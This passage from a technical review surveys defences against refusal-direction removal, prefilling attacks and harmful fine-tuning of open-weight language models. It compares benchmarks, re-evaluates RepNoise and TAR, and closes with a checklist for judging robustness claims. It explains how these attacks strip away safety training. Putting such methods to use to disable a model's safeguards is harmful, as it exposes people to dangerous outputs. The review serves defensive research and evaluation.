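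The experiment differs from real training in several ways. The model is small, the questions are harmless and in English, and each training step uses a single example. The mathematics covers supervised training on refusals but not the preference and reinforcement methods that usually follow. Labunets estimated the direction on the same prompts he used for testing, which helped the attack, but the attack removed only one direction. He doubts that varied refusals would be a complete defence by themselves.

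Varied wording might also spread only the part of the signal that controls wording. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* sorted steered refusals into five kinds, such as claims that the model is unable to help. The most common kind depended on which direction was added, but all the directions produced a similar trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. A model trained on sixteen openings could therefore have one shared decision to refuse and sixteen ways to phrase it. Removing the direction had a weaker effect in Labunets's experiment, which is some evidence against this, unless the extra variation made the average a poorer estimate of the shared decision.

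### Extended refusals

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, changed the length and structure of refusals. Each of their training refusals has three parts: a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a short ethical reason. For example, when asked how to fake an email address for a phishing attack, the model explains what email spoofing is, declines to give techniques and describes the harm phishing causes. They expected these more detailed answers to spread out a signal that short, formulaic refusals concentrate.

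The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write extended refusals for 4,289 harmful prompts, and added 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. They fine-tuned three models on these 10,000 examples, then estimated new refusal directions on each one. For the attack, they chose the direction whose permanent removal reduced refusals most while leaving at least 70% of answers coherent. The table gives percentages, with refusal rates measured on 550 harmful questions.

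| Model | Refusals | Refusal rate before removal | Refusal rate after | MMLU before | MMLU after | Coherent answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Original | 100.0 | 20.7 | 47.5 | 46.8 | 100.0 |
| | Extended | 100.0 | 92.7 | 46.4 | 41.8 | 89.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Original | 93.1 | 15.1 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 100.0 |
| | Extended | 100.0 | 90.9 | 65.0 | 64.5 | 98.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Original | 93.8 | 13.6 | 60.9 | 59.6 | 100.0 |
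| | Extended | 100.0 | 96.7 | 59.6 | 54.4 | 96.2 |

Removing the refusal direction cut refusal rates by at most 9.1 percentage points in the extended-refusal models, compared with about 80 in the originals. The training itself lowered MMLU scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points and raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by 10 to 18%. Removal then lowered MMLU scores more in the defended versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5B than in the originals, though not in Qwen 3B. It also nearly doubled perplexity in the defended Qwen 1.5B. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal had become entangled with other abilities.

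The researchers did not train a control model on the same 4,289 prompts with short refusals, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the new format. Extra refusal training alone can matter a good deal, as it did for Gemma 7B in Yu and colleagues' tests. Brugere and colleagues also point out that the extended-refusal study used one type of attack, with no competing defences or repeated training runs.

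Abu Shairah and colleagues also didn't measure over-refusal. Their training might reduce it, because Kim and Kim (2026) found in *Refuse without Refusal* that stock openings make over-refusal worse. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary instructions, changing only the structure of the refusals. When the training refusals opened with a stock statement, the model answered 39% of harmless questions that look risky. It answered 58% when the statement came in the middle and 71% when the refusals gave only the reasons. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2 to 3% on one test set, but rose from 2% to 6% on another when the stock statement was absent. Kim and Kim suggest that stock statements teach a model to react to risky-looking words. They didn't report how these changes affect direction removal.

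### Spread out, moved or scored differently

To explain why extended refusals are robust, Abu Shairah and colleagues measured the distance between the average final hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts. Removing the refusal direction shortened this distance by 38% in the original Qwen 1.5B but by only 13% in the extended-refusal version. They conclude that the refusal signal had spread over several dimensions.

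Their own figures for Llama 2 7B cast doubt on that explanation. After removal, the distance was 83.3 in the original model, which refused 20.7% of harmful questions, and 61.0 in the extended-refusal model, which refused 92.7%, so a large distance evidently doesn't ensure refusal. The smaller proportional change means the removed direction accounted for less of the difference between the two averages. That could be because refusal depended on several directions, or on one that the attack didn't find.

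The format of the answers suggests that the attack may have missed a direction. A standard refusal starts with its first word, so the signal to refuse must be present by the end of the prompt, where attackers usually estimate the direction. An extended refusal opens with an overview that would suit a harmless question just as well. The refusal itself can come several sentences later, so the signal may form only during the answer. Permanent removal acts on every token, so this later signal must differ from the estimated direction to survive. It could still be a single direction, and estimating directions from the answer as well as the prompt would help to settle whether it is.

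The method may not spread refusal across token positions either, although Brugere and colleagues describe it that way. Each training answer still has one explicit refusal, placed later and followed by reasons. Abu Shairah and colleagues didn't test prefilling, which would show whether the model can refuse at other points.

The scores may also flatter the longer answers. The main judge was a language model that classified answers as safe or unsafe. If removal stopped a model from refusing but left it writing neutral overviews, the judge could count those answers as successful refusals. A model trained on short refusals has no such harmless material to fall back on. Abu Shairah and colleagues confirmed the high scores with a second judge, but it was also a safety classifier and could make the same mistake. (Their appendix says that the judges differed by at most 4 points, but for Qwen 1.5B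 the scores were 96.7% and 89.3%.)

Incoherent answers can explain only a little of the effect. In the extended-refusal Llama 2 7B, 10.9% of answers were incoherent after removal. If these came from the same test questions and the judge counted every one as a refusal, about 82% of answers would still have been both coherent and safe. The training clearly made the model less harmful under this attack, but it is much less certain whether the model still refused, and by what internal mechanism.

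### Safety in the first few tokens

Moving a refusal later in the answer is relevant to another weakness of safety training, which Qi and colleagues call shallow alignment. They compared chat models with their base models by measuring the KL divergence between the two models' predictions at each token of harmful answers. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so safety training had mostly changed how answers begin.

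A model can appear safe with little more than a standard refusal opening. When Qi and colleagues started the base Llama 2 7B's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For the base Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Neither model had received any safety training. They had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining a request rarely then fulfil it.

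The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x)\; P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

where $h_1$ is its first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Suppose the first factor is 0.001 and the second 0.9. The harmful answer is then very unlikely, with a probability of 0.0009. But if an attacker supplies the first token, the probability of the rest is 0.9. Normal training seldom corrects this. People who write example refusals don't begin them with harmful text, and reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, which rarely begin that way once it has learned to refuse.

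Qi and colleagues measured the consequences in Llama 2 7B. When they supplied five tokens of a harmful answer, the model produced a harmful continuation 42.1% of the time, and supplying 40 tokens raised this to 57.0%. Harmful fine-tuning also changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens, and six weight updates raised attack success from 1.5% to 87.9%.

### Recovery after a harmful opening

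Qi and colleagues' remedy is to train the model to stop partway through a harmful answer. They took 256 harmful requests $x$, each with a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. Training shows the model the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer and rewards it for continuing with the refusal:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] - (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(y' \mid x')\big]$$

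The second term preserves the model's original answers $y'$ to harmless instructions $x'$, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Half the time $k$ is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise $k$ is a random number from 1 to 100. The loss covers only the refusal, so the model doesn't learn to write the harmful opening.

After this training, attacks that supplied 40 harmful tokens succeeded 4.5% of the time instead of 57.0%. GCG's success rate on one test set fell from 65.6% to 19.0%, although training had used no GCG prompts. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Harmful fine-tuning could still make the model unsafe, though in several cases to a lesser degree than before.

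Qi and colleagues also tried penalising changes to the first five tokens, a defence meant for companies that run fine-tuning for their customers. The penalty cut attack success after harmful fine-tuning of the original Llama 2 7B from 88.9% to 4.6%. It can't protect published weights, because attackers can choose a training objective that leaves the penalty out.

Later tests showed that models trained to recover quickly from a harmful opening do so less reliably as the opening gets longer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) began a recovery-trained Gemma 2 9B's response with 500 harmful tokens. The model refused 47 to 61% of the time across four test sets, while the original model almost never refused. They checked only the next 50 tokens for standard refusal phrases, so they may have missed refusals that were worded differently.

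The model's hidden states appear to retain evidence of harm during an answer, even when the model doesn't act on it. Zhang and colleagues took the formatting tokens that normally open the model's turn and reinserted them partway through an answer. Simple classifiers could tell harmful answers from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy using the hidden states at those tokens, but were much less accurate using the states at the last token the model had written.

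Training in stages may also deepen the effect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses each token of harmful answers. Its staged method averaged 9.0 over tokens 20 to 100 across three models, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO.

### Depth over tokens and the number of directions

A model that can refuse at any point in an answer may use the same direction every time. If so, removing that direction at every token would disable all its refusals. Another model might have several directions that can each trigger refusal, but only at the first word, which leaves it open to prefilling.

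Two defended versions of Llama 3 8B come close to these extremes. Coalson and Hong's fail-closed model withstood the removal of all ten directions found in training, but it was vulnerable to prefilling. The version of DeepRefusal trained on harmful openings without any direction removal withstood prefilling but was vulnerable to direction removal.

Recovery training protected Llama 3 8B well against direction removal in Coalson and Hong's tests, but DeepRefusal's openings alone did not. Differences in the two studies' training data or evaluations could explain the gap. Recovery training was much less effective on Gemma 2 9B. A developer can't assume that a model able to refuse late in an answer will also withstand direction removal.

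The two kinds of training can complement each other. When *Beyond Surface Alignment* left the harmful openings out of DeepRefusal but kept the direction removal, the model became less resistant to GCG.

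## Comparing the defences under the same attacks

Most results so far come from the people who designed each defence, and they chose their own attacks, models and judges, so figures from different papers are hard to compare. Brugere and colleagues surveyed earlier defences against direction removal and found that no paper tested its method against more than one form of that attack, compared it with more than four rival defences or used more than five base models. To get comparable figures, they ran the same five attacks on seven defences, including their own, INSEP, which trains a model so that harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the difference in means.

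### The benchmark

Three of the other six defences, ReFAT, ART and AMRA, also target direction removal. AMRA disguises the refusal signal under random aliases. The remaining three, circuit breakers, LAT and Booster, were not designed to counter direction removal but might still help against it.

Four of the five attacks edit the weights. The first removes the difference in means, the second removes it with an offset, the third removes several local directions, and the fourth searches automatically over ways to remove directions. The fifth attack is prefilling. The simulated attacker has the weights and unlimited computing power.

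Brugere and colleagues applied the defences to eight chat models from six families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each defence three times with different random seeds and ran three of the attacks three times on each resulting model. These nine combinations separate random variation in the defence's training from random variation in the attacker's estimate. Earlier studies had repeated at most one of the two steps, the training or the attack.

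### How the score works

To avoid rewarding models that refuse everything or write nonsense, the benchmark's composite score combines harm with measures of quality:

$$\text{score} = (1-H)\times\min(C,\,D,\,1-R)\times\min\!\left(1,\frac{M}{M_0}\right)$$

$H$ is the average harm over the five attacks, from 0 to 1. $C$ is the share of answers that are coherent, $D$ the share that address the question, and $R$ the share of harmless requests the model refuses. $M$ and $M_0$ are the MMLU scores with and without the defence. The middle term uses only the weakest of its three measures, so coherent answers can't make up for constant refusals.

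The next table works through the score for four versions of Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Version | Average harm | Weakest quality measure | Share of MMLU score kept | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.075 | 0.936 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Undefended | 0.504 | 0.949 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| AMRA | 0.063 | 0.527 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| ReFAT | 0.696 | 0.961 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

ReFAT's average harm is 0.696, so the first term of its score is 1 − 0.696, or 0.304. Its weakest quality measure is 0.961 and it loses no general ability, so its score is 0.304 × 0.961, or about 0.29.

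AMRA has the lowest harm of all the defences on this model, but only 52.7% of its answers address the question, and its MMLU score falls from 78.2% to 66.3%. Its composite score is 0.937 × 0.527 × 0.85, or 0.42, which is lower than the undefended model's. The result also varied widely between training runs (standard error 0.197), so some of the three AMRA models were probably much less damaged than others.

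Because the formula multiplies its terms, halving a model's usefulness lowers the score as much as halving its safety. A developer who worries mainly about catastrophic misuse might still prefer the damaged AMRA model to the undefended one, even though the AMRA model scores lower.

### Scores across the eight models

The table below gives averages over all eight models, except for AMRA, which is averaged over seven. The worst-case score uses the harm from whichever attack did the most damage instead of the average harm.

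| Defence | Average harm | Composite score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| LAT | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| Undefended | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| AMRA | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 |

INSEP had the highest composite score on every model. Every other defence scored below the undefended version of at least two of the models it was applied to, and ReFAT did so on five of eight.

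ReFAT's result is the most surprising. It protected well against direction removal in Yu and colleagues' own tests, but here average harm was higher with ReFAT than with no defence. Brugere and colleagues used the published settings to train ReFAT on other models, which those settings may not have suited. That can't be the whole explanation, because when they searched 100 configurations on Qwen 2.5 7B, the best score they reported was 0.398, still below the undefended model's. Coalson and Hong also had trouble reproducing ReFAT. The original results may well be right for the original models, but a developer shouldn't expect to reproduce them on a new model by following the paper.

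The averages also hide weaknesses that an attacker would find quickly. LAT almost completely stopped prefilling (average harm 0.003) and did nearly as well against removal with an offset (0.043), but its harm under the automated search was 0.506. When only the worst attack counts, LAT's score falls by 58% and INSEP's by 7%.

Tuning can make this problem worse. In the same kind of search over settings, one configuration of circuit breakers raised the method's score on Qwen 2.5 7B from 0.459 to 0.763. Harm was at most 0.031 under four of the attacks, but simply removing the difference in means, the oldest attack of the five, still produced harm of 0.824, so the configuration's worst-case score would be only about 0.16.

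### How far to trust the ranking

Brugere and colleagues designed the benchmark and the score as well as INSEP, the defence that scored highest. Some of their checks support the result. INSEP has an advantage against prefilling because its training includes answers with compliant openings, which most of its rivals' training lacks. But leaving prefilling out of the score only lowers INSEP's average from 0.799 to 0.789, with ART second at 0.540.

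The attackers also estimated their directions from prompts that largely overlapped INSEP's training data. This could have made the defence look stronger than it is, since INSEP had trained the model to hide the signal on much the same prompts. In a separate test on Llama 3.2 1B, where the attacker used a different collection of prompts, harm was 0.033 with INSEP and 0.489 without it. The overlap therefore doesn't seem to explain much of INSEP's effect.

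Changing where the attacker looks had more effect. Standard INSEP hides the signal at the last token of the prompt. When the attacker could choose among the last five tokens, worst-case harm on Llama 3.2 1B reached 0.328 with standard INSEP and 0.795 with no defence. Training INSEP on all five positions lowered its worst-case harm to 0.133. The main benchmark therefore somewhat overstates how well standard INSEP would withstand a more thorough attacker.

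The benchmark leaves out RepNoise, TAR, DeepRefusal, extended refusals and fail-closed alignment, so it can't rank INSEP against several of the strongest candidates. It also leaves out harmful fine-tuning, because none of the defences helped much against it in Brugere and colleagues' short trial. That is a sensible reason to omit it, but harmful fine-tuning should matter more than the ranking to anyone who publishes weights. A score of 0.799 means that a model resists four kinds of weight edit and one kind of prefilling, but an attacker can use other attacks.

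### Repeating the tests of RepNoise and TAR

The developers of RepNoise and TAR tested their methods against harmful fine-tuning, and both groups reported substantial resistance. Tamirisa and colleagues concluded that TAR was the first method to remain robust under the tests they considered. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated those tests on the models each group had released. They kept the original threat models but changed small details of the attacks.

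The smallest change was to shuffle the training data. The original RepNoise code always presented the attacker's examples in the same order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, in a different order each time. The published figures fell within the range of these runs. But at two of the three learning rates, the worst run left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama 2 7B after the same attack.

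TAR also proved less robust on retesting. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and that a third raised accuracy on the biosecurity questions to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each of these three attacks five times, each attack's best run exceeded 60%, close to the score of Llama 3 8B before TAR. The best run matters more than a typical one because an attacker who fails can try again.

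Other small changes had similar effects:

- Replacing each group's own training code with a standard library made the attacks on both defences more reliable, even with the same nominal settings.
- TAR caused very large weight updates in the first few steps of an attack, which may have broken the model before it could relearn anything. Attacks that kept training stable recovered most of the restricted knowledge consistently.
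- With the usual test format, an early TAR model scored about 25% on the biosecurity questions, the same as guessing. When the researchers put the questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers, it scored over 45% with no fine-tuning at all.

The last result means that part of TAR's apparent unlearning came from how the test collected answers. The usual format compares the probabilities of the letters A to D as the model's next token, but a model can retain the knowledge needed to answer even when its next token is unlikely to be a letter.

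Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on harmless data. Just 100 harmless examples largely restored RepNoise's willingness and ability to answer harmful questions. TAR recovered much of its accuracy on the biosecurity questions after fine-tuning on text that its own training had treated as safe to retain. Tamirisa and colleagues had found almost no recovery after training a TAR model on economics, so the outcome evidently depends on the choice of harmless data or the training setup. Even so, the recovery Qi and colleagues found means that much of the knowledge was still in the model, because unrelated data shouldn't bring back knowledge that training has removed.

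Averaging results over many attacks can also hide the ones that succeed. In the version that Qi and colleagues examined, Tamirisa and colleagues averaged over 28 attacks on the biosecurity model. Twenty of these used the same dataset with different training settings. Only two trained small adapters instead of all the weights, and both groups found that adapters largely defeated TAR. Suppose 26 attacks leave accuracy at 25% and two raise it to 65%. The average is then about 28%, which looks like near-complete protection even though an attacker could use either of the two methods that work.

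Tamirisa and colleagues corrected their own results and asked Qi and colleagues to test a newer version of the TAR model, which became the main version tested. The newer model no longer revealed its knowledge when the question format changed, but it had become overly sensitive to harmless biology questions. Qi and colleagues' evidence rules out the claim that either defence reliably withstands fine-tuning within its stated limits. They don't claim that the defences are useless, since some attacks still failed or took more effort.

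### Later tests of tamper resistance

Two benchmarks from 2026 made this kind of testing more systematic. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks on 21 models with published weights. Eight of the attacks fine-tune the model, two of them on harmless data, and the ninth disturbs its internal representations. The models included five defended versions of Llama 3 8B, among them ReFAT, circuit breakers, TAR and LAT. For these five, the researchers used the weights released by each defence's developers, so the results don't depend on someone else's reimplementation of the defence.

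They tried 40 configurations of each attack on each model and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test by no more than 10%. Without that limit, the harm judge rated some attacked models as dangerous even though they had lost too much ability to be of much practical help. Even with the limit, each of the 21 models reached a harm score above 0.74 out of 1 under at least one attack.

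Yu and colleagues built ReFAT against prompt attacks, so this test was outside its purpose. The result counts more against TAR. The choice of harm test seems unlikely to reverse the main finding, but it could affect the finer comparisons. Hossain and colleagues found that increases on their main test correlated only moderately with increases on three others (0.54 to 0.71).

In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) attacked eleven models by fine-tuning each for 500 steps. Every 100 steps, they multiplied the model's error rate on biosecurity questions, their measure of safety, by a measure of its general ability. The model's score is the average of these products over the attack.

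Averaging the two measures separately and then multiplying the averages can give the wrong answer. Suppose a model is perfectly safe but useless for the first half of the attack, then fully capable but completely unsafe for the second half. Both averages are 0.5, and their product is 0.25. The average of the products is zero, because the model was never safe and useful at the same time.

TAR scored lowest, at 0.145 in the paper's table (the text gives 0.161). The LAT version of Llama 3 8B scored 0.321, the circuit-breaker version scored 0.297, and an undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316. The differences among those three mean little, because each test had only 100 questions and the undefended model is a slightly different version of Llama, but the gap between them and TAR is too large to dismiss.

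TAR's safety averaged 0.917, but its ability averaged only 0.144. Dahlgren and Muhamed conclude that TAR makes the model safe but stops it working properly. A safety score of 0.917 means the model answered only about 8% of the biosecurity questions correctly, when guessing among four options would give 25%. The model probably often failed to produce an answer that the scoring program could read. A broken model could do this, but the low ability score could then be partly a problem of format, as it was in Qi and colleagues' test.

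A developer who never publishes weights may still have a reason to run tampering tests. Brugere and colleagues cite an argument by Che, Casper and colleagues, in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), that tampering gives conservative estimates of a model's worst-case abilities. On this view, tampering tends to overestimate what a model can do, which is the safer mistake when deciding whether to release it. But the estimate is conservative only if the attacks are strong. The first tests of TAR also used tampering, and they made the model look much safer than it was.

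### A checklist for claims of robustness

Anyone assessing a new defence can check whether its developers did the following.

1. State the threat model, including what the attacker may change and how much effort the attacker may spend. Qi and colleagues compare this with the certification of safes. One rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and nobody takes it to mean that the safe is impossible to open.

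2. Adapt the attack to the defended model. Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, notes that attackers restored their success rate to 65% against a defence based on a decoy signal once they estimated the direction again. His own defence lets the attacker remove refusal but trains the altered model to give wrong answers. To test it, Russinovich derived each attack afresh from the defended model and confirmed that the attack had worked before looking at how well the defence had done. He had also fixed the criteria for success in advance, and one of his eight models failed them.

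3. Repeat both the defence's training and the attack with several random seeds, and say how many attempts the attacker gets. When Kuo and colleagues tried one randomly chosen variant of direction removal against TAR, it succeeded on 13% of requests from one test set. When they counted a request as broken if any of 96 variants worked, the figure was 68%.

4. Report the worst attack beside the average. An attacker needs only one method that works, but the average is still informative because it gives some idea of how long the attacker would have to search for it.

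5. Check what the model writes after an attack. Brugere and colleagues gave 500 harmful prompts to a version of Llama 3.2 1B defended with ART. A program that looked for standard refusal phrases counted 163 evasive replies as compliance, most of them some form of "I'm not sure what you're asking". A harm judge would count the same replies as safe. Neither label tells a developer that the model has stopped responding sensibly.

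6. Measure over-refusal, especially on harmless questions close to the restricted subject. A broad test of general knowledge might contain too few biology questions to reveal that a model now avoids the subject.

7. Fine-tune the defended model on harmless data and test its safety again. Many users will do this anyway with no wish to remove the safeguard. The test also helps to distinguish knowledge that a model lacks from knowledge it has only stopped showing. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models passed it, and RepNoise and TAR did not.
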